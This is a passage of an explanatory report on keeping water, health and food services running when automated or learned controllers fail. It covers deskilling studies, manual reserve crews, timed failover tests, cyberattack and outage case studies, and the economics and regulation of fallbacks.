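In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggested that AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that these percentages represented only 31 and 16 cancers, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether a doctor saw them. They thought an unmeasured difference between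 the patients was a more likely explanation.

They are probably right about the cancers. But if the matching missed a difference big enough to double the number of cancers, it may also have missed differences that affect the main result.

The best-designed study so far is Norwegian. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was taken away. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found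 neither lasting improvement nor lasting loss.

The study was too small to settle the matter. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

The three studies make a rapid loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review, appraised only the Polish study on this point and called it a signal. The larger gap for a waterworks is that none of the doctors went long without practice, whereas an operator whose controller works well might not set a dose by hand for five years. In Poland and Japan, the doctors kept doing roughly half of their examinations without AI, and in Norway the AI period lasted months.

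### What pilots forget first

Airline pilots come closer to that situation, because autopilots have flown most of each flight for decades. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, gradually removing the automation. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning the instruments and flying by hand, but they had mostly kept these skills, even those who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a moving map, working out the next navigation step, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

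Manual skills lose precision without regular practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This fits Bainbridge's expectation that people lose the fine adjustments first. The two studies of pilots are compatible, since a pilot can be less precise and still land safely.

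An operator who hasn't dosed by hand for a year will probably remember how to open the valve, but is more likely to have trouble noticing that a sensor has stuck, working out how long a change takes to reach the outlet, or remembering what to check next. Practising only by following the dosing table on a calm day would leave most of these skills untested. A trainer should sometimes hide a reading, or give the crew a false one and time how long they take to doubt it.

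Nobody has established how often waterworks operators need to practise. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator, but that requirement is based more on a regulator's judgement than on experiments. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled dozens of studies of unused skills and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that skill at thinking tasks faded faster than skill at physical ones. Practising every three months is a sensible starting point for the waterworks, but crews should practise more often if they are noticeably slow each time.

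Operators can also get some practice on an ordinary shift without touching the plant. Before looking at the controller's dose, they measure the river and write down the dose they would set. This takes a few minutes and gives each person perhaps 200 attempts a year. It keeps them thinking for themselves, which was associated with improvement in the logic-puzzle experiment. Their written doses can also be compared with the controller's over time to see whether their judgement is drifting away from it. The exercise won't teach them to run the pumps, and nobody seems to have tested it at a waterworks.

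### Thirty operators and 120 days

A week has 168 hours. If each operator works 40 of them, covering every hour takes 4.2 crews, or five after allowing for holidays and sickness. Five crews of six make 30 people. If each person practices four days a year, that is 120 person-days. At an invented cost of $400 per person-day, the practice costs $48,000 a year, or about ten cents per resident.

Employing the people is much more expensive. With the controller on, the waterworks needs only ten operators. If the other 20 cost $80,000 a year each, keeping them on the permanent staff would cost $1.6 million a year. The main decision is therefore where those 20 people should come from.

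The waterworks needs 12 of these people quickly, enough for two crews of six to cover the first few days in 12-hour shifts. The rest need to arrive within about a week, before exhaustion starts causing mistakes.

Crews practise best by running the real plant without the controller. If each crew does this for one shift every three months, the plant has 20 unassisted shifts a year, which use all 120 person-days. The simpler mode produces 70% of normal output, so an eight-hour shift takes about 10,000 cubic metres from the tanks, and the plant needs some spare capacity to refill them afterwards. It makes sense to start with full tanks and to leave the independent chlorine alarm and the automatic shut-off working. Ten operators can't fill these crews alone, but each pair could practise with the same four reserves every time.

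Retired operators are the obvious reserves. Many ran the plant by hand for years, and a modest annual payment plus wages for practice days might be enough to keep them. But some will move away or become too ill to work, and the pumps and valves will change after they leave. If three out of 20 drop out each year, none will be left after about seven years. Operators who retire later will have spent their careers watching the controller, so they can replace the old reserves only if they have also practised running the plant by hand. The waterworks could also train current employees, such as laboratory staff, who test water every day, and maintenance crews, who know the pumps.

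Neighbouring waterworks can lend people as well. Water utilities in the United States already help each other through state networks, mostly after storms and floods. Ten neighbours that each send two operators would supply all 20. The borrowed operators would understand pumps and chlorine but not this river, so it would help if they had joined an unassisted shift there beforehand.

Mutual aid fails when everyone needs it at once. If a bad update stops the same controller at 20 waterworks, they need 400 extra people between them and have none to lend. An aid agreement is considerably more useful with a neighbour that uses a different controller, or none, than with a neighbour that uses the same controller.

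For the invented waterworks, the reasonable choice is to keep the ten operators, build a reserve of 20 from retired staff and other departments, and run unassisted shifts with everyone in both groups. Mutual aid can then provide extra staff if an emergency runs long or fewer reservists are available than listed.

### If people do the job worse than the machine

A finance director could object that the waterworks bought the controller because it sets chemical doses better than people do. Paying staff to stay practised at a task the controller does better looks wasteful, and they use chemicals slightly less efficiently on every shift they work without it.

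The worse dosing does only a little harm, judging by the 4% of chemicals that AI saved in K-water's pilot project, and the waterworks' alarms and shut-off still protect people during practice. The objection is stronger in medicine. If AI does help doctors find adenomas, they will miss some on AI-off practice days that they would otherwise have found, which is a good reason to do more of the practice in simulation.

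The objection also rests on the wrong comparison, between operators and a working controller. Operators take over only when the controller has failed. They can then supply 70% of normal output, and without them the only supply is whatever is left in the tanks.

In the invented example from earlier, 30 hours with dry taps costs $12.5 million. If operators need practice to start within 12 hours instead of 48, that practice is worth $48,000 a year as long as such a failure would otherwise happen at least once every 260 years. No waterworks has a record long enough to show that its controller is more reliable than that. By the same calculation, permanently employing 20 extra people is worthwhile only if the controller would otherwise leave the town dry at least about once every eight years. The finance director is right to resist hiring them, at least while reserves and neighbours can do the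 work.

Some tasks, such as the split-second balancing of a power grid, are too fast for people to take over, however much they practise. Bainbridge thought that failures within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build a plant if they can't provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable. People still have to find the fault and restart the system afterwards, so they should practise those tasks.

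Other tasks are slow enough for people to do but far too large. A supermarket chain's software might decide every day how much of each of 20,000 products to send to each of 500 shops, which is ten million decisions. If one person can make 2,000 sensible decisions a day, the chain would need 5,000 people to replace the software. It can't keep that many in reserve, and they would have no way to coordinate if it could. But a few dozen people could repeat last week's deliveries, drop most of the products, and spend their time on bread, milk, baby formula and the shops that ring to say they have run out. The chain should have them practise that simpler job and check beforehand that the warehouse can accept an order the software didn't write.

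## Testing whether supply survives a failure

Trained reserves and a dosing table protect a town only if people can start using them before the stored water runs out. Managers can estimate whether there is enough time by adding up hours, but they can't trust the estimate until they have switched the system off and timed what happens.

### Adding up the hours

A supply survives a failure if four times together are shorter than the time the buffer lasts:

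notice + decide + assemble staff + restore output < buffer

Suppose the controller at the hypothetical waterworks stops when the tanks are full, and the plant produces nothing until staff start dosing by hand. They take three hours to realise that restarting the controller won't help. The second column covers a silent failure that nobody notices for ten hours.

| Step | Controller stops | Controller doses wrongly |
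|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Decide | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Assemble staff | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Restore output | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Fallback starts | Hour 14 | Hour 21 |

With an 18-hour buffer, the waterworks has four hours to spare in the first case and is three hours too late in the second (counting badly treated water as no water).

Even in the first case, the town isn't safe yet. By hour 14 it has used about 58,300 cubic metres, which leaves 16,700. Hand dosing produces only 70% of normal output, so the tanks keep falling:

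extra hours = water left ÷ (hourly use − hourly output) = 16,667 ÷ (4,167 − 2,917) ≈ 13

The taps run dry around hour 27 unless people use less. If they cut their use by 15% once hand dosing starts, the remaining water lasts about 27 hours instead of 13. If they cut it by 30%, the water level in the tanks stops falling. The waterworks should therefore prepare its water-saving appeal in advance and send it out as soon as the managers decide to switch.

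An early appeal to use less water might almost prevent a shortage in the second case. If the town cut its use by 30% from hour 11, seven hours' worth of water would last ten, and the tanks would run dry just as hand dosing started. But badly treated water has been flowing into the same tanks. If it mixes completely with the old water, it makes up about 43% of what the tanks hold after ten hours. People might have to boil the water, or use it only for flushing toilets.

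### How much buffer the plant really has

Tanks are rarely full. Many waterworks fill them at night and let the level drop during the day, so the test should use the lowest level on an ordinary day. In the first case, the tanks must be at least 78% full when the controller stops, or they will be empty before hour 14.

The four times also vary, so it's safer to use the slowest crew's times than the average. If each step took 50% longer, the fallback would start at hour 21, even though the controller had failed in the most obvious way.

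A waterworks that fails the test can store more water or respond faster. Each extra hour of buffer needs about 4,200 cubic metres of storage. An independent chlorine alarm that cut the time to notice a silent failure from ten hours to three would help as much as adding 29,000 cubic metres of storage, and would almost certainly cost far less. Water in very large tanks also loses more chlorine because it stands longer.

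Once the fallback is running, supply also depends on other stocks. The waterworks has enough disinfectant for ten days and enough diesel for two, which may not last through a long repair. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises critical infrastructure operators to assume that telephones, the internet and suppliers may all be unreliable in a crisis, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency wants operators to be able to run safely while cut off "for weeks to months".

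### Switching the controller off on purpose

The best way to measure the four times is to actually disconnect a limited part of the plant from the controller. Suppose the example waterworks has four parallel treatment lines. The managers disconnect one of them during a night shift without warning the crew. An observer records when the crew notices, who makes the decision, when each person arrives and when the line produces acceptable water again.

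The crew should also lose access to the controller's data. If they can still see its last recommended dose, or look up what it did on a similar day, the exercise tests whether they can copy the controller. They should have only the gauges, hand samples and paper instructions they would have in a real failure, and they shouldn't call the controller's supplier.

A harder version of the test leaves the controller's screens on but gives the crew false readings. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises operators to rehearse plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. The agency had attackers in mind, but a learned controller that sets the wrong dose puts the crew in much the same position.

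The test succeeds if one line, which normally produces 25,000 cubic metres of water a day, produces at least 17,500 in degraded mode, with enough chlorine and little enough dirt. The observer should also record everything the crew could not do, such as turn a seized valve, find a key or log in to a pump without the controller. Each item needs someone responsible for fixing it and a date for trying again.

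A crew that copes well in a test of one line may be overwhelmed by all four, because the lines share a chemical store, a laboratory and a limited number of people. The waterworks could start with one line, later try two, and then test the whole plant for a few hours in a season when people use little water.

Passing a few times isn't strong evidence either. By the 5% standard used earlier for track records, five live tests without a failure don't rule out a fallback that fails 45% of the time. Repeated exercises are most useful for finding things to fix.

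### Desk exercises and live ones

In a desk exercise, managers talk through an imaginary failure. This takes an afternoon, harms nobody and can cover disasters that no one would stage, such as the loss of 20 waterworks at once. It is a good way to find out that two people each think the other has the authority to switch off the controller, or that the emergency telephone list is three years old.

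People in a tabletop exercise tend to assume that the physical steps will work. Someone says "we'd go to manual", everyone agrees, and nobody learns that going to manual takes nine hours or that a contractor removed the handwheel. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had practised for a cyberattack and had detailed plans before a large one hit it in 2019. Its managers said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that they still had not imagined anything on that scale.

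The waterworks could sensibly hold a desk exercise every few months and at least one unannounced live test a year. The live test could replace one of the planned shifts run without the controller, and the times recorded in it should then replace the guesses in the desk exercise.

### When the test does the damage

The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 happened during a test of emergency power. Operators wanted to see whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They had disabled some safety systems and let the reactor fall into an unstable state at low power, and it exploded.

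A waterworks can't fail that badly, but it can send unsafe water to half a million people. Because the crew is deliberately working without data, observers in another room should have the full set of readings and the authority to stop the test. The alarm and the shut-off stay on, as in the practice shifts. Water from the line goes to waste until samples show it is safe. The managers should write down the stopping conditions beforehand, because people who have spent weeks planning a test are reluctant to abandon it.

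A small test puts little water at risk. If one line produced nothing for eight hours, the waterworks would lose about 8,300 cubic metres, or 11% of what its tanks hold when full. Risking that much to find a seized valve is acceptable when the tanks are full and the river is calm. A hospital ward has no such reserve, so it should rehearse the loss of its records system with extra staff present, and use a simulator for anything that keeps a patient alive.

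Managers who say that even a limited live test is too dangerous for their plant shouldn't tell anyone that the supply would survive an unplanned failure. They may be right about the danger, but a failure at 3 a.m. would be considerably more dangerous than a planned test with full tanks and extra staff.

### Power back in hours, computers back in months

Large failures serve as unplanned tests of supply. On 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. Attackers had used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three distributors. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They also wiped computers, ruined the devices that let control rooms operate breakers remotely,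 and cut backup power to a telephone system.

The distributors sent engineers to the substations to work the equipment by hand, and power was back within about six hours. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated the effect on the country's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a small share of customers. But more than two months later, the distributors still could not operate the breakers remotely, so they had to keep up manual operation for months.

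Norsk Hydro took longer to recover from its attack. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, spread through the company's computers. It had entered months earlier through an infected email attachment from a trusted customer. Hydro shut down its network and refused to pay. Most of its machines did not depend directly on the locked computers, but the factories had lost their order books and customer lists.

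Workers searched wastepaper baskets for printed orders. One Belgian plant carried on almost normally because its sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. Some machines had been automatic for so long that no current employee had run them by hand, and retired workers came back to help. Halvor Molland, a senior Hydro manager, later said the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and needed to put some manual controls back.

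Nine days after the attack, four of Norsk Hydro's five business areas were producing at normal speed with manual workarounds, according to the company's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). In the fifth, most units were at 80% to 85% of normal, but one was at 40% to 50%, up from 20% the day before. Claims Journal (2019) reported that production was near normal by 5 April, while billing and reporting still lagged. Molland said that most of the group worked more or less without computers for six to eight weeks. The company put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $90 million at the time).

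Aluminium isn't an essential good, but the case is useful because Hydro was unusually open about what went wrong. Paper orders and retired operators, both cheap, made a large difference. But Hydro was partly lucky, because it had planned for neither.

### A faulty update and a food distributor

On 19 July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers by making the company's security software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed someone to restart them in a special mode and delete a file. If a hospital had 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians who each needed ten minutes per computer, repairing them all would take about 42 hours of continuous work.

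Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego studied the effect on American hospitals by checking which of the hospitals' online services stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. More than 200 of these had disruptions to services directly related to patients, such as health records. Most services returned within six hours, but a small share took more than two days.

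Hospitals used paper in the meantime, and some postponed operations that could wait. Tully and colleagues did not measure whether any patients were harmed. They also couldn't confirm that every affected hospital used CrowdStrike's software, and the company rejected their findings partly for that reason. Their count may be too high, but it seems unlikely that hundreds of hospitals had unrelated problems that morning.

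United Natural Foods (UNFI), which supplies about 30,000 shops and other locations in North America, found intruders in its systems in June 2025 and shut down the systems that handled orders and deliveries. Staff took orders and picked goods with whatever tools still worked. The company was shipping from most of its warehouses again within about a week (UNFI, 2025). In the *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025), executives said electronic ordering returned after 10 days and the core systems after 20.

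The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales and spent about $20 million more than usual on manual work and spoiled food. Cybersecurity Dive reported sales of $7.7 billion for that quarter, so the lost sales equal roughly four normal days. The disruption lasted 20 days, so the workarounds preserved about 80% of normal sales on average. The first week was much worse, and local news showed empty shelves. The executives were also talking to investors and had reason to stress the recovery, though it is harder to make sales figures look better than they are.

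### What carries over to learned systems

All four failures were in ordinary software rather than learned systems, and three were deliberate attacks. They are still good evidence about what people have to do after a computer stops working, because staff need paper copies, working manual controls and somebody who remembers how to do the job without the computer, whether the lost system followed written rules or had learned from data.

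A fault in a learned controller may be harder to repair than the CrowdStrike and Hydro failures were. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update, and Hydro had backups from before the attack. A backup of a learned controller has the same faults as the original, so restoring it may not fix anything, and the supplier may have to train and test a new one.

These failures were also obvious. Screens went dark, cursors moved and ransom notes appeared, so people noticed quickly. A learned system can fail silently, and the hours before anyone notices may then be the largest part of the total, as in the waterworks example. Recovery times from these four cases therefore probably underestimate how long recovery would take for a learned system with a hidden fault. They could overestimate it for a system that has only lost its computer, because the attackers had damaged many machines at once and the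 victims had to check all of them.

Ukraine's engineers and Hydro's pensioners had mostly done the work by hand before, an advantage that Bainbridge expected later generations of operators to lack.

### The claim about 72 hours

Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that food can be available and still not move, because a digital system has to approve each shipment. In his scenario, the approval system freezes while loaded lorries wait. Records begin to diverge from physical stock within days, and people have to intervene manually after about 72 hours. By then, he warns, companies may have no paper procedures and no staff trained to use them.

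Very little evidence supports the 72-hour figure. Alzuhair attributes the pattern to "previous incidents" but gives no data or source for the number, and he calls the scenario a stress test, not a prediction. The incidents he mentions don't support the figure well either. When ransomware stopped the meat company JBS in 2021, all its plants were running again within about four days, and the company said it had lost less than a day's production.

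UNFI's experience suggests that 72 hours is too late to start manual workarounds, since its staff began them almost at once and shelves still emptied. It also shows that food can move without the usual digital approval if customers and suppliers cooperate. Alzuhair's claim that firms abandon manual procedures because they cost money is better supported, since Hydro found the same in its factories.

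A single deadline for all food makes little sense because some stocks last much longer than others. Suppose a shop holds one day of bread, three days of milk and 20 days of rice, and the distributor needs two days to start taking orders by hand and another day to deliver. The shop then has no bread for two days, the milk arrives just in time, and the rice doesn't run out. A distributor can do this calculation for its 50 most important products in an afternoon, and the results will be more useful than a single 72-hour deadline.

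### What to restart first

UNFI restored ordering first, then incoming deliveries and the systems for paying and collecting bills, and customised reports last. Hydro put people's safety first and preventing uncontrolled emissions second, ahead of production. Molland explains in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) that heavy machinery can hurt people if it loses power suddenly.

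For the invented waterworks, a similar order would begin with the independent alarms and the shut-off valve, because nobody can safely restart anything without them. Communications and pumps come next, then hand dosing, then the system that orders chemicals. Billing can wait for weeks, but not indefinitely, because the waterworks has to pay its suppliers. The learned controller comes last because it improves a supply that already works, and restarting it early would add an unexplained system to a plant that people are still trying to understand.

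Some customers also need to be supplied first. After a cyberattack in April 2025, the British supermarket chain Co-op sent scarce stock first to rural "lifeline" shops (Co-op, 2025). According to the BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales*, people felt the shortage most in rural areas where the Co-op is the only large supermarket. City shoppers can usually walk to a competitor. The waterworks would similarly put hospitals and dialysis patients first, and it needs a list of them on paper.

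If the taps have run dry, the restart takes much longer. Dirty water may have entered the pipes through leaks, so crews have to refill them slowly, flush them and test the water for bacteria. The usual laboratory test takes about a day. Missing the deadline by one hour can therefore leave the town without safe water for well over a day, which is a good reason to want several hours to spare in the timing test.

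The tanks also take time to refill. If the plant can produce at most 110,000 cubic metres a day and the town uses 100,000, refilling empty tanks takes seven and a half days. If a second failure happened during that time, the town would have much less water in reserve, so it is a bad time to experiment with the controller.

### Matching the records to the stock

When a stopped system restarts, its records are only current up to the moment it stopped. Suppose the waterworks' ordering program stops when the store holds 2,000 kilograms of chlorine, enough for ten days of normal use. Operators run the plant by hand for five days and use 700 kilograms, which they record on paper. When the program restarts, it still shows 2,000 kilograms, but the store holds 1,300.

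If the program reorders when its records show eight days' supply, it will wait two more days. By then the real stock will be down to four and a half days. If delivery takes a week, the waterworks will run out of chlorine two and a half days before the lorry arrives, even if the controller has run perfectly the whole time.

To recover reliably, staff should block automatic orders before they turn the program back on, count what is in the store, enter the paper records in date order and investigate any difference. In a warehouse with 20,000 products, they can't count everything first, so they should start with goods that spoil, sell fast or could hurt someone if mislabelled. Delta Air Lines had a similar problem after the CrowdStrike update. Its computers were working again, but its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with all the changes, and the airline cancelled thousands of flights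 over several days.

An outage may also distort the later forecasts of systems that learn from sales data. A program that forecasts demand from the average of the last four weeks will cut its milk forecast by a quarter if one of those weeks shows no sales, even though people wanted milk that week and couldn't buy it. Someone has to mark the outage in the data before the program learns from it.

### Trusting a system again after an unexplained failure

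If engineers find the cause of a failure, they can recreate the failure, apply a fix and check that it works. This is harder when a controller works again after a restart but nobody knows why it failed.

Watching a controller before relying on it can rule out only frequent failures. A sensible first step would be for the waterworks to run the controller for a month in an advisory role, with operators setting the doses themselves and comparing them with its suggestions. The ENEOS chemical plant did this for six months before giving its learned controller any control. But by the rule of three, a month without failures can't rule out an average of one every ten days. Ruling out one a year would take three years without failures, and the operators would be exhausted long before then.

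Aviation offers a better model. In October 2008, a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending data with false spikes, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators spent three years on the case and never found what had triggered the fault in the unit, but they did find why the flight computers had acted on the bad data. Airbus changed the computers' software so that similar spikes could not cause another dive, and A330s kept flying.

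The same approach would let the waterworks' managers ask whether the plant would survive the same failure tomorrow, which is a question they can answer. If the controller stopped, they need full tanks and a crew that has just shown it can start within 14 hours. If it dosed wrongly, they need an independent alarm that would have caught that error, and they should confirm this by running the alarm on the readings from that day. They can then let the controller resume running one treatment line at a time, during the daytime and within narrow dose limits, while keeping the reserves on call.

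The managers should also not let the controller set doses in the conditions in which it failed. If it failed when the river was both muddy and cold, operators can take over whenever both readings cross a set limit, even if this means dosing by hand for several weeks each winter. If it failed on an ordinary day and no alarm could have caught the error in time, the managers can't set such a limit, and the controller should keep its advisory role.

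## Deciding who pays and what the law should require

It costs money to run a plant by hand until its controller has regained some trust, and to keep crews trained to do so. The main reason to involve the law is that the company that owns the plant would pay these costs, while its customers would suffer most of the harm if it didn't.

### Why a sensible company may refuse to pay

Suppose the invented waterworks has a 1% chance each year of losing its supply for five days. This would cost the company £2 million in repairs and unpaid bills, and the public £60 million, or £24 per resident per day. The average yearly loss is therefore £20,000 for the company and £600,000 for the public. A fallback that prevents the loss costs £300,000 a year. It would save society an average of £620,000 a year, but only £20,000 of that would go to the company, so a manager looking after the company's money could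 reasonably turn it down.

The answer changes a lot with the yearly chance of the loss:

| Yearly chance | Average loss to the company | Average loss to everyone | Who gains from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2,000 | £62,000 | Nobody |
| 1% | £20,000 | £620,000 | Society, but not the company |
| 5% | £100,000 | £3.1 million | Society, but not the company |
| 20% | £400,000 | £12.4 million | Both |

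Society gains once the annual chance of a loss is above about 0.48%, or one loss in 207 years. The company gains only when that chance is above 15%, or about one loss every seven years. Between those figures, a company acting in its own financial interest will leave the town unprotected.

Nobody has a good estimate of the real chance of such a loss. Showing that it is below 0.48% would take 620 plant-years without one, by the rule of three. Publicity is a poor guide too. After a nationwide halt to US flights and failures at banks and Microsoft, a CISA official found that recent network outages were up only "a little bit" on the previous 52 weeks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). That is some evidence against panic, but a count of ordinary outages is very weak evidence about rare five-day ones.

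The managers can still decide, because the average loss depends only on the average of the chances they consider plausible. Suppose the engineers think it is 70% likely that the chance is 0.1% a year and 30% likely that it is 3%. The average is 0.97%, which makes the fallback worth about £600,000 a year to society, even though the engineers think it will probably prove a waste.

The value of the fallback also depends on how well it works. At a 1% risk, a fallback that fails half the time is worth £310,000 a year, barely more than it costs.

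One remedy is to make the company pay for the public's losses. With £62 million at stake, it would buy the fallback in its own interest. But a company can't lose more than it has, as Manheim pointed out. If this one is worth £20 million, its average loss is at most £200,000 a year, and risking bankruptcy is still cheaper than buying the fallback. Compulsory insurance could cover the losses the company can't pay, though the insurer would have to guess the same unknown probability.

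Spread over 500,000 residents, the fallback costs 60 pence per person a year. A regulator that sets water prices could let the company add this cost to its bills. The company would then have the money but little reason to keep the fallback working, so someone would have to check what the money had bought.

### Competition and backups that everyone shares

A waterworks usually has no direct competitor, but its suppliers do. Suppose two firms sell disinfectant at the same price, and each spends 2% of its revenue on a fallback for its production software. If one firm drops the fallback, it can cut its price by 2%, and buyers will see the lower price but not the missing fallback. If the software has a 1% chance of failing each year, the cheaper firm has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure. By then, the firm that kept its fallback may have lost its customers.

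*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that investors and competition reward quick savings more reliably than redundancy, apprenticeships or institutional memory. Rohde thinks AI makes this worse because its output looks like the work of the people it might replace. Even when everyone acts in good faith, managers can conclude that they have replaced the skill too, hire fewer people, and discover what they have lost only when something breaks.

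Rohde relies on existing studies, mostly of software development, and collects no new data. In one of them, a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The slowdown is probably out of date, since the tools have improved a great deal, but managers could still misjudge what a tool does for them.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is more hopeful about competition. He applies Perrow's idea of normal accidents to AI and argues that firms and countries that cope well with repeated accidents could outcompete those that develop AI fastest. His argument is more convincing for a country, which bears most of its own losses, than for a company that bears £2 million of a £62 million loss.

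Companies that do pay for a fallback may all be paying for the same one. Suppose a contractor owns five mobile treatment units and sells emergency cover to 20 waterworks. If the waterworks fail independently, the contractor will almost never run out of units. If a bad update stops all 20 at once, 15 get nothing, even though each could truthfully have told its regulator that it had a contract.

Plans to switch to another AI supplier have the same weakness. Demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), so there may be little spare capacity to switch to. A regulator that collects all the contracts can see this problem, which a single customer can't see in its own contract.

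### What existing rules require

Most AI rules require a system to be trustworthy, while resilience rules require a service to continue when something it relies on fails. Different departments usually handle the two sets of rules, and Shelby says these departments rarely share a list of the company's systems. A company can therefore approve an AI system without anyone asking how the company would manage if the system were unavailable.

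| Rule | Who it covers | Is a working fallback compulsory? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Banks and other financial firms | In effect yes, because services must stay within limits on disruption | In force |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Not for the supplier's customers | In force |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | In effect yes, with regular tests | In force since January 2025 |
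| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers and users of certain AI, including some in utilities | No, the system must be trustworthy | Start in December 2027 |
| US and allied guidance on industrial AI | Operators of critical infrastructure | No, but the agencies advise having one | Voluntary |

The British rules let a bank choose how to stay within its limits, but it has to show that it could do so in "severe but plausible" circumstances. That would be hard without a working fallback. The regime for critical third parties covers the suppliers instead. The Treasury can designate a company whose failure would threaten the financial system, and regulators then supervise it. Shelby reports that commentators expect big AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. Supervision may make a failure less likely, but it doesn't give customers a fallback if a supplier fails.

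DORA applies similar ideas across the EU. It requires financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

These rules apply to finance, so they don't protect a town's water. The EU AI Act does cover some utility systems, because its high-risk category includes AI "safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The makers' duties will include managing risks, keeping records and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The EU originally planned to apply these duties from August 2026. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require the customer to have one. A waterworks could therefore buy a compliant controller and still leave the town without water for 30 hours when the controller stops.

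The dosing controller may not even count as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A chlorine alarm fits that description better than the controller.

The document closest to what a waterworks needs is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* ("operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment), but it isn't law. Agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), issued it in December 2025. It advises operators to make sure that any process run with AI can go back to ordinary automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how bad the AI's performance must get before this happens.

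The agencies also suggest checking whether an established technology would do the job, asking whether a product can run without a constant internet connection, and getting control over when its AI features are on. They warn that staff may lose their manual skills and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The advice is good, but a company that ignores the part about fallbacks still saves an average of £280,000 a year in the example above.

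Some older rules require a fallback for an essential good, though they don't mention AI. The operators that keep North America's main power grids running must have a backup control centre, be able to switch to it within two hours and test it every year. But both centres can run the same software, so the rule protects better against a fire than against a bad update to that software.

### Acting while the equipment is new

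*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that the timing of safeguards is critical. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The paper warns that AI is repeating this pattern with higher stakes. As AI displaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course.

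They recommend taking well-established practices for adopting risky technology in critical systems and applying them to AI now, before changes become too expensive. They address this to companies, non-governmental bodies, and all branches of US federal and state government. They also think the current boom in AI investment can cover the cost of making AI more resilient, though not for long.

The argument about timing is very convincing for physical equipment. Suppose manual valves add £50,000 to the price of a new treatment line but cost £400,000 to fit later, when crews have to stop the line and cut into the pipes. If there is at least a one in eight chance that the waterworks will eventually want the valves, it should buy them at the start. The valves will also be useful whatever software the plant runs in ten years. The argument is weaker for detailed rules about AI models, which may not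 suit the next generation.

### Whether to call AI critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and food. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, urges the president to add AI. It applies four tests that CISA proposed for new sectors. A sector qualifies if it provides a common function, losing it would severely damage the country, existing rules manage its risks badly, and official coordination is likely to help.

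Designation would give AI a lead agency, security standards and formal ways to share information about threats. The group stresses that other sectors rely on models built by a few companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to many systems. It also points out that data centres are already targets, since Iran attacked Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

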